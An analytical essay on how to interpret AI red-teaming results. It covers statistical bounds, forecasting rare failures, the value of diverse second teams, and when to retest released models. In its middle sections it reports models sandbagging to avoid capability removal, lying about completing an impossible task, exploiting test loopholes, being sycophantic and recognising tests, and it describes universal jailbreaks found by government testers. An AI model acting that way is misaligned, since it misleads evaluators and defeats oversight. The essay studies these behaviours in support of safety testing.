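Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security firm. Kaur claims no new mathematics, since Hanley and Lippman-Hand had formalised the rule of three by 1983. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence, which the rule of three also requires, deserves scrutiny.

Test prompts often come in families. Testers may write 40 templates and produce 25 variations of each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse most of the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each family and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent ones. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure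 rate then rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%, or 100,000 possible failures in 10 million requests. If all the variations in a family always got the same result, the 1,000 prompts would count as only 40. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model where families have a large effect.

Tests by skilled attackers create a similar problem, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial rather than a hundred. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different person. Counting each message as a trial would make finding nothing look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

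Published reports often don't make clear what they are counting. The model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts can draw a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one. Kaur's preliminary review of nine such documents from AI companies found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials.

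### Learning from near misses

The rule of three treats every refusal alike, although some refusals are much closer to failures than others. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt it refused once might be answered on the hundredth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this variation to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred in testing. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the company's own models.

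The first step was to measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be estimated by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. Calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer takes less computation, because it needs only a single run of the model. Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest.

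The forecast extends the pattern among those few. Each probability *p* becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of rare floods, suggests that for many kinds of data the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here ψ is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fitted *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a test, then extended the line. A test of 1,000 prompts shows roughly how high the riskiest prompt in 1,000 scores, and the extended line predicts the score of the riskiest in 100,000.

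To check the predictions, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and compared them with the results from much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% did. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the truth were 0.1% or 10%.

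The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The team also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

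This improves on counting refusals because it draws information even from tests that find no failures. But most of the experiments tracked one specific harmful sentence rather than every useful answer, and the largest predicted deployments were no more than a thousand times the size of the test. The forecasts also assume that the prompts in use will resemble those in the test, as does the rule of three when it refers to comparable requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model they face.

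### When the test does not resemble real use

Red teams choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so their failure rates can be far from what users experience. GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe reply about 18% of the time on OpenAI's deliberately difficult harassment prompts. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns in ordinary conversations might break the same policy, before other safeguards took effect. Developers need hard prompts to find faults and ordinary ones to estimate how often users will meet them. Even if a model passes a test made of hard prompts, it may still fail in conversations that no tester thought of as an attack.

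*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the method behind OpenAI's estimate for ordinary use. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. In 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, while tests on difficult prompts did so in 7. But one misbehaviour was 21 times as common in real use as forecast, and overall the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming no change from the previous model. Williams and colleagues also expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is 300 cases in 10 million replies.

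More realistic prompts can also make tests harder for models to recognise. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 models with published weights to sort conversations into tests and real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, though even the best did worse than people had in an earlier study. Many of the 24 had mostly learned to recognise the format of tests, and some fell to chance once tests and real requests shared a format. Some awareness may not show in a model's answers, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test and deployment prompts.

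It is hard to predict how awareness of a test will change a model's behaviour. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a harmful request was part of a real situation, average compliance fell from 18% to 12%. When they told the models that a grader would assess the reply, it fell to 13%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Tests therefore don't always make a model look safer than it is. But these were fairly small models, and a model that works out for itself that it is being tested may behave differently from one that is told.

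### When a model may be hiding something

Evaluation awareness matters most when a model could gain from a misleading result. For instance, a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test, to hide a dangerous skill. The test would then find nothing even though the model has the skill. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in artificial settings to avoid having capabilities removed.

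Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a similar way. It led the model to understand that a high score might cause its developers to remove the relevant knowledge or block its release, then checked whether its answers got worse, which they didn't. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two versions of one test and 99.6% correctly on another, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. But in 52% of the samples on that last test, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, and sometimes it named the kind of test. In the comparison without the incentive, the share was 0%.

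GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised the test and done what it thought the testers wanted. Only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, so the model must have answered nearly all of the other 48% of the samples correctly too, which counts against the idea that it behaved well only when it said it suspected a test. But it may have had suspicions that it left out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also treats the model's awareness of being tested as a reason for caution about the result.

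A model may still suspect that it is being tested when it shows no sign of it. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced this suspicion in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of being tested, or its awareness might just be harder to see. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, wrote in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that far less bad behaviour in future models could make it more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

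The likelihood ratio explains METR's worry. Suppose a badly behaved model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. It will pass as often as a good model does, so the ratio is 1 and a clean result is no evidence that the model is good. More prompts won't help, because the model follows the same policy on all of them, so a thousand answers amount to a single trial. A clean result provides some evidence if testers can make the tests harder to recognise, or can check the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs of concealment. Nobody has shown that current models are this consistent, and GPT-5.5's frequent remarks about being tested suggest that at least some test awareness is still visible.

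### What a developer may claim

After a clean result, a developer can fairly say what it tested, how many independent trials it ran, and which failure rates the result makes unlikely for requests of that kind. For example, it could say, "We found no failures in 1,000 independent attempts, so a rate above 0.3% is unlikely for similar requests." The result does not justify saying "The model does not do this." The developer should also name the model version and safeguards it tested.

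Before drawing even a modest conclusion from a test that found nothing, evaluators have to check that the test worked. A model may appear unable to do something dangerous because it refused the task, a file was missing or the scorer rejected correct answers. OpenAI recommends that evaluators look through samples for such problems every time they run a test. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 because of a configuration problem in the version it received. OpenAI's system card rightly didn't present this as a test that found no problems.

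A developer who makes a claim about capability also has to report how much effort went into the test. If a model failed to complete a dangerous task, the developer can claim only that it failed with the tools and budget the testers used. If its score was still rising when the budget ran out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For a claim about safeguards, the developer should likewise state what kind of attacker the testers imitated, because safeguards that resist amateurs may not resist experts.

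Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes more evidence than developers might expect. Kaur calculates that a test with AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 3,700 prompts for each model. If two models pass a short test, the developer can't conclude that they are equally safe.

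Test results after a repair also need careful interpretation. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak that initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks against GPT-5.6 Sol. After OpenAI added protections, the rate fell to 0%. OpenAI limited its statement to "this attack", which was all the evidence supported. It also wrote in its system card that the UK institute expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those the institute had already reported.

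When a test finds no deception or other misalignment, the developer should also publish any signs that the model was aware it was being tested, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. Sometimes evaluators should decline to give a verdict. Apollo gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment, according to Anthropic's system card, which Ivanov quotes in a forum post. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers and to leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

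For the rarest and worst harms, no feasible amount of testing can justify a release by itself, even if it finds nothing. A developer that still wants to release the model needs other reasons to think the harm is unlikely or containable, such as evidence that the model lacks a skill the harm requires, or safeguards that have caught deliberate attempts in tests. If it has none, it should say that its tests can't show whether the model is safe enough to release, rather than report that they found nothing.

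## Why would a second team find what the developer missed?

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the final version.

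OpenAI changed the safeguards after the institute reported to it, so its own staff had probably missed this weakness. They had spent far more than six hours with the model, so lack of time probably wasn't the reason. If a second team is useful because it differs from the first, a developer with a duty to other people to search seriously for danger can't fully meet it by having the same staff search twice.

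### Where the differences come from

Testers tend to find the kinds of fault they have learned to look for. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined software flaws with agent hijacking, and OpenAI credits it to a team that knew both conventional computer security and agent security. Specialists in only one of these fields might have dismissed the flaws or never found them. Similarly, a tester who reads only English can't tell whether a reply in Bengali gives dangerous medical advice, and running more tests in English won't reveal the problem.

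Teams also disagree about what counts as harm. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task and checked whether the model admitted it couldn't be completed. The model lied about finishing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. A team that defines harm as dangerous instructions would have no reason to set such a task, although a false claim to have finished a hospital's software could do serious damage.

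The same disagreement affects how people read results. OpenAI measured whether GPT-5.5's replies broke its policies in simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected in *GPT 5.5: The System Card* that this does not measure what he cares about most, whether a reply helps or harms the user. A reply could comply with OpenAI's policies and still not help someone in distress.

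OpenAI also said that GPT-5.5 performed "on par" with GPT-5.4 on its difficult prompts, and that the declines in most categories were not statistically significant. The score for extremism fell from 1.000 to 0.925. Short tests often miss real declines, and a sceptical reader would want to know which categories had significant ones. Mowshowitz, looking at a decline on another of OpenAI's tests, presumed that GPT-5.5 was similar to its predecessor or modestly worse. Both readings are reasonable, but OpenAI, which was planning the launch, chose the one more favourable to its model.

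An outside team can lose this advantage if it borrows the developer's definitions. UK AISI used malicious requests that OpenAI had written. In the outside campaigns against GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, some testers used OpenAI's scoring guides, and others used guides that experts wrote and then matched to OpenAI's risk categories. Shared definitions make it easy to tell whether a safeguard enforces the developer's policy, but they can't reveal a harm that the policy overlooks.

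Incentives also differ. A developer's testers work beside the people who built the safeguards, often with a launch date approaching, and a serious finding makes trouble for colleagues. A bounty hunter earns nothing without finding a flaw. Outsiders have their own incentives, and their freedom to report bad news depends partly on who pays them and on what terms. Even so, one group may hope to find a fault that another would rather miss.

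Finally, teams may have access to different parts of the system. In its 2025 work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, UK AISI could use unreleased prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the misuse monitors. It also tested the product end to end and found configuration faults that let harmful content pass in or out without triggering moderation. A team with access only to the separate parts could have missed these faults. Limited access can be useful too, because someone with only a chat window has to try what an ordinary user would try.

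### Why different strengths matter more than repetition

Suppose a model has 100 flaws. A team of security specialists has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 of them, but only a 10% chance of finding each of the other 50, perhaps because those appear only in medical conversations or in languages the team doesn't speak. On average, the team misses 5 of the easy flaws and 45 of the hard ones, or half of the total.

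The developer now hires a second team, and each team misses half the flaws. The share that both miss depends on what the second team is good at. It would be a quarter (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) if the two teams' misses were independent.

| Who tests | Missed, of the 50 easy for the first team | Missed, of the 50 hard for the first team | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team alone | 5 | 45 | 50 |
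| With a second team that has the same strengths | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 |
| With a second team that has the opposite strengths | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

The second team is equally skilled in both cases, since it would miss 50 flaws working alone. It finds only 9 new flaws if it has the same strengths as the first team, but 41 if it has the opposite strengths. A developer that kept hiring teams with the same strengths would need 17 of them to miss fewer than 9 flaws.

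Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee analysed the same problem in 1985 for a different purpose. Engineers who need a very reliable program sometimes have several teams write it separately, hoping that the versions won't all fail at once. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the versions will tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Applied to testers, their result is

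share missed by both = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate

The variance measures how much the miss rate differs from flaw to flaw. Here the rates are 0.1 and 0.9, each 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The share of flaws missed by both teams is therefore 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. If every flaw were equally hard to find, the variance would be zero and the share missed by both would be the expected 0.25.

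In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the analysis to teams that deliberately work in different ways. The covariance then replaces the variance, and it is negative when the flaws that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other. With exactly opposite strengths, the covariance is −0.16, so the chance that both teams miss a flaw is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. A well-chosen second team can therefore do better than one whose successes are unrelated to the first team's.

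Real teams are never exact opposites, and nobody knows in advance which flaws will be hard to find. But a developer usually knows which professions, languages and kinds of access its first team lacked, and can recruit a second team to fill those gaps.

Who suffers from the remaining flaws also depends on whether the two teams have the same strengths. If they do, nearly all of the 41 flaws left after testing are hard ones. If these appear mainly in Bengali, Bengali speakers bear almost all of the remaining risk, however much testing was done. Hansson's objection to adding up losses regardless of who suffers them applies here, because repeated testing by similar people mostly protects those whom the first team already protected.

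### Estimating the flaws that both teams missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing what share of a second catch carries marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two teams of testers. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 12 were among the first team's 40. The first team had therefore found 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, then its 40 flaws are 40% of the total:

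40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate is far more informative than a report that two teams found 58 problems and the developer fixed them all.

The calculation assumes that the second team is no more likely to find a flaw the first team found than any other flaw. Shared blind spots break this assumption, because both teams find the easy flaws and the large overlap makes their search look nearly complete. In the example of the 100 flaws, two teams with the same strengths would each find 50 and would have about 41 in common. The estimate would be 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. Since the teams would have found 59 different flaws, the developer would conclude that only about 2 remain, when the true number is 41.

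The estimate can also be too high. Teams with opposite strengths would have only about 9 flaws in common, which gives an estimate of 278 when there are only 100. But shared blind spots are more likely in red teaming, because testers often come from similar professions and study the same published attacks. Flaws that neither team could find don't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out. A developer should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

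Testers must also decide whether two findings are the same flaw, which is often unclear with language models. Two teams that get past a safeguard with different wording may have found one weakness or two. If the teams in the first example had counted only 8 flaws as shared, the estimate would have risen from 100 to 150. Teams should agree on a rule for matching findings before they compare their lists.

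### What bug bounties show

Software companies have paid outsiders to find security flaws since the 1990s, so there is much more data on ordinary software than on AI models. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards paid by 35 public bounty programmes on the website HackerOne. Within one programme, a researcher's chance of reaching a given number of finds fell to a little over a quarter of its previous value each time that number doubled. Later finds brought larger rewards, but not large enough to make up for the falling odds.

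New researchers kept finding new flaws. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory of software testing by Robert Brady, Ross Anderson and Robin Ball, which holds that each tester has a distinct mixture of skills and habits that exposes some flaws and not others. Under this theory, once testers have found the flaws that suit their mixture, they have much more difficulty finding another. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to spend more effort on recruiting newcomers than on keeping researchers who have already done well. They also criticise the ride-hailing company Uber for using its bounty programme to select a few researchers to hire, because this treats good researchers as interchangeable.

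Part of this pattern may have other causes. Researchers can stop searching because a newer programme offers easier money, and Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. A company with many flaws may also attract many researchers. Maillart and colleagues had no record of the hours anyone worked, so they couldn't tell whether a person had run out of ideas or lost interest. The difference may not matter much to a company choosing between a tired tester and a fresh one.

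A more direct measure is how often two people find the same flaw. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined 25,358 security reports about Chromium, the software Google Chrome is based on, and 6,066 about Firefox. They counted a rediscovery each time another person independently reported a known flaw.

| Version of the browser | Chromium flaws rediscovered | Firefox flaws rediscovered |
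|---|---|---|
| Public release | 8.63% | 9.27% |
| Development version | 4.26% | 12.37% |

These low rates may understate how many flaws more than one person could find. A fifth of the flaws were fixed within five days, which left little time for anyone to find them again. Companies also usually don't pay for duplicates, so a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw has little reason to report it. Rediscoveries clustered soon after the first report, and Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. The example above also divided flaws into easy and hard, though real flaws don't fall into two neat groups.

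The study also compared flaws reported by employees with those reported by outsiders. In Chromium, employees most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported errors in which a program uses memory it has already given up. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error, but their reports still differed significantly in the overall mix, the severity of the flaws, and the parts of the browser affected.

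Atefi and colleagues also found a gap between the flaws that outside bug hunters report and the flaws that attackers exploit. They could identify only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so the comparison is rough. Attackers had concentrated on public releases and more severe flaws. In Firefox, relatively few of the outsiders' reports involved the component that attackers exploited most. Bringing in outsiders widens the search, but a company still has to direct some of them to the places where an attacker would look.

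Model failures resemble software bugs in that both can go unnoticed in a system too large to inspect completely, and both may appear only when someone tries an input the builders never imagined. But a software bug usually sits in particular lines of code, and correcting those lines removes it. A model's failure is often probabilistic, with no particular line to correct, and thousands of different prompts may trigger the same underlying weakness. An attack that works on one model may also work on another. The browser studies are therefore good evidence that different people find different things, but their 4% to 12% is not a reliable estimate of how often two red teams would find the same flaw in a language model.

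### Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Most of the evidence from AI models comes from the companies, in accounts published jointly with government institutes or after the institutes' tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. The institutes tested the system on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment and kept testing afterwards.

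The institutes found weaknesses at both stages, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses. One jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but left the wider class of weakness in place. When Anthropic published its account in September 2025, it was still using another jailbreak to improve the system. It didn't report the number of weaknesses or any success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much the second teams contributed.

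OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison between UK AISI's work on biological misuse and three other campaigns that OpenAI ran alongside it against the same kind of safeguard. Those three campaigns took more than 5,000 hours in total, but UK AISI's dozen or more reports still led OpenAI to change its products, its policy enforcement, and the training of the classifiers that detect misuse. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and set off many moderation flags in the process, which would probably have got a real attacker banned.

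This comparison doesn't isolate the value of a fresh team, because UK AISI's skilled people could also see the monitors' reasoning and work with account bans switched off. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for real attackers to find. Privileged access helps testers find weaknesses before anyone else does, but it makes the number of findings a poor measure of current danger.

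NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms that the institute found security issues in both companies' systems. It refers readers to the companies' own posts for the improvements that followed, so the details of the repairs come largely from the developers. Companies also have more reason to publicise a test that ended in a quick repair than one that found nothing or found something they couldn't fix. Without a list of all such tests, nobody can calculate how often a second team finds a serious flaw.

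VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the research organisation FAR.AI found only three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent in 40 hours. FAR.AI still criticised the design because the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use. If an attacker defeated the monitoring, much of the protection could fail at once. An attack success rate would not have revealed this weakness, and knowing about it may be more useful to the developer than another successful attack.

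Safeguards have improved. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute also reports that vulnerabilities remain. As the easy ones disappear, a second team that uses the same methods as the first should find less and less, which strengthens the case for choosing a different kind of team.

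### When rivals tested each other

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, then published the results simultaneously in August. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models tested as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for the tests, so the results describe the models more than the finished products.

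The companies chose different tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's, which covered sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI examined whether Claude models respected the order of priority among conflicting instructions, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided inventing facts or behaving deceptively. Each company had developed its tests out of concern about its own models, and by running them on a rival's, it could learn whether those concerns applied more widely.

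According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), neither company found serious misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

It is less clear that these tests revealed anything the developers had missed. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, having withdrawn a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that April. OpenAI (2025) pointed out that GPT-5, launched before the results appeared, showed substantial improvements in areas including sycophancy and hallucination, but that doesn't establish that Anthropic's findings led to them. The exercise is better evidence that competitors can agree to examine each other's models and publish unflattering results. A rival has the expertise to test a model and a motive to find its faults,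 though it may be tempted to go easy if it expects its own models to be tested next.

### Duplicated work and unfamiliar systems

A second team will rediscover some known flaws, especially the easy ones, and a developer might object that this wastes weeks. To reduce the duplication, Anthropic gave the government testers documentation of known vulnerabilities, details of how its safeguards worked and direct access to the classifiers' scores, so that they could concentrate on promising areas. Duplicates also help a developer decide what to fix first, because an attacker may well find a flaw that two teams found independently.

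The objection that outsiders know the system less well is stronger, because inexperience can make a model look safer than it is. Test results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory during a test. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could still use the relevant parts. An outside team that didn't know this would have underestimated the model. The amount of text allowed per attempt also matters. In a UK AISI hacking exercise that OpenAI cites, a tenfold increase improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the limit.

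Outsiders can overestimate a model too. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the model's work and found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests. Excluding these lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Outside teams can also be short of time. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had about a week with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It didn't systematically test resistance to jailbreaks, and said it was still uncertain whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

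Most of these disadvantages come from a lack of information or time, and the developer can provide both. OpenAI now advises outside evaluators on how to draw out a model's full abilities and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. Anthropic reports that long collaborations let outsiders discover more complex vulnerabilities than single tests do. Insiders can't correct their own blind spots as easily, because they don't know what they are missing.

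Help from the developer can also narrow the new team's search. A team that starts by reading the developer's list of known attacks may begin to think like the developer, and the overlap between the two teams' findings is then no longer useful for estimating how many flaws remain. The developer can avoid much of this problem by explaining at the start how to run the system, but holding back its list of findings until the new team has searched for a while on its own. The teams can then compare their lists, estimate how much both have missed, and spend the remaining time on areas that neither has covered.

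## When is it worth testing a released model again?

A developer can't keep hiring new teams to test the same model forever, because skilled testers who work on a model already in use have less time for models that nobody has examined. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with European AI law, commits them to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life but doesn't require them to repeat assessments that are "still appropriate". A developer therefore has to work out what makes an old test inappropriate, and whether a new one is worth paying for when nothing obvious has changed.

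### What makes an earlier test out of date

A red team's results apply to one version of a model, with particular safeguards, instructions and tools, facing attackers with particular skills and budget. If any of these change, the results may no longer be reliable.

The model itself can change without getting a new name. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI then received a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Ten attempts per version are too few to be sure of the difference, since the newer version would do this much better by chance about 18% of the time even if the two were equally capable.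 But the newer version also completed, in 3 of 10 attempts, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before.

Safeguards and standing instructions can change even faster. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's instructions in one night, which left no time for a new red-teaming campaign.

A released model is also worth testing again when it gets new tools or new users. Scale AI, a company that sells AI testing, compares tools to household cleaners that are safe separately but dangerous when mixed. A harmless model may become hazardous once it can run code, browse the web or make payments. A reply that is acceptable in a writing tool may be dangerous from a medical adviser, so a hospital can't rely on tests of the writing tool.

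A model can become easier to attack without changing, because attackers invent new methods. Sometimes the developer makes a new method possible, for example by raising the maximum input length, which lets attackers send longer inputs than the first testers could try.

### Bigger budgets and better harnesses

Attackers may also have more to spend than the testers did. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model that can use more tokens can work on a task for longer. In the UK AISI exercise, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, an attacker can buy that improvement for the price of the original test, which will then have used fewer tokens than real attackers can afford.

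Testers sometimes deliberately limit how many tokens a model can use. In another set of hacking exercises, AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. With the token limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. Testers who relied only on the first result would have missed an ability that the model had without any further training.

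A better harness can have a similar effect. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used OpenAI's own coding agent to build a harness that applied its jailbreak to many requests. OpenAI warns that a test limited to simpler prompting would support a narrower claim about the safeguards. Changing the harness also makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. METR retested earlier models after it expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software.

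Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code expects signatories' elicitation to match the capabilities of likely misusers, for instance in computing power, tools and further training. A test that met this standard last year may fail it now if misusers have become better equipped.

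However, OpenAI notes that testers with too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is, and it recommends reporting the expected cost of each successful attack. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average. That might deter a casual attacker, but not a criminal gang hoping to steal millions.

### Would a free test always be worth running?

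Suppose nothing has changed, and someone offers the developer another test for free. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Frank Ramsey had sketched the result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

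An example shows why the theorem is plausible. Suppose keeping a model online is worth $4 million if the model is sound and costs $20 million if it has a serious flaw, while withdrawing it is worth $0 either way. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, keeping it online has an expected value of 0.9 × $4 million − 0.1 × $20 million = $1.6 million. A perfectly accurate test would let the developer keep a sound model online and withdraw a flawed one, which raises the expected value by $2 million, to 0.9 × $4 million = $3.6 million.

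Good's proof covers imperfect tests as well. Someone who decides now must choose one act for every possible result, whereas someone who waits can choose the best act for each result. Where *e* is a possible result, *A* is an available act and EU is expected utility,

Σ Pr(*e*) × max EU(*A* | *e*) ≥ max Σ Pr(*e*) × EU(*A* | *e*)

The left side is the average value of choosing the best action after seeing the test result. The right side is the value of choosing, before testing, the single action that does best on average. They are equal if the same action is best whatever the test finds. So a developer gains nothing from the test if it has no better option than keeping the model online, or if it will ignore the result.

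Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that a "free" test must take no time and forgo no other opportunities, as well as require no money. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, identifies two further assumptions, one of which is that the test doesn't alter the thing tested. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello tests a match by lighting it, which shows that it was dry but also uses it up. A red team has a milder version of this problem if its prompts end up in the training data for the next model, because it can no longer use them to test that model fairly.

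Skyrms also assumes that the decision-maker is certain to draw the right conclusion from the result and then choose the best act. Companies can fail to do this, as OpenAI did when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its testers' warnings.

Philosophers have also found stranger exceptions. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz imagines a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. Learning the villain's name for free would spoil the novel, so the reader is better off not knowing. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the hand's position only to within one place on either side. If the hand is at 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. Anyone who glances and then bets on odd or even will therefore always favour the wrong one, and can know this beforehand.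 Ahmed and Salow accept that this account of what a glance teaches is open to dispute.

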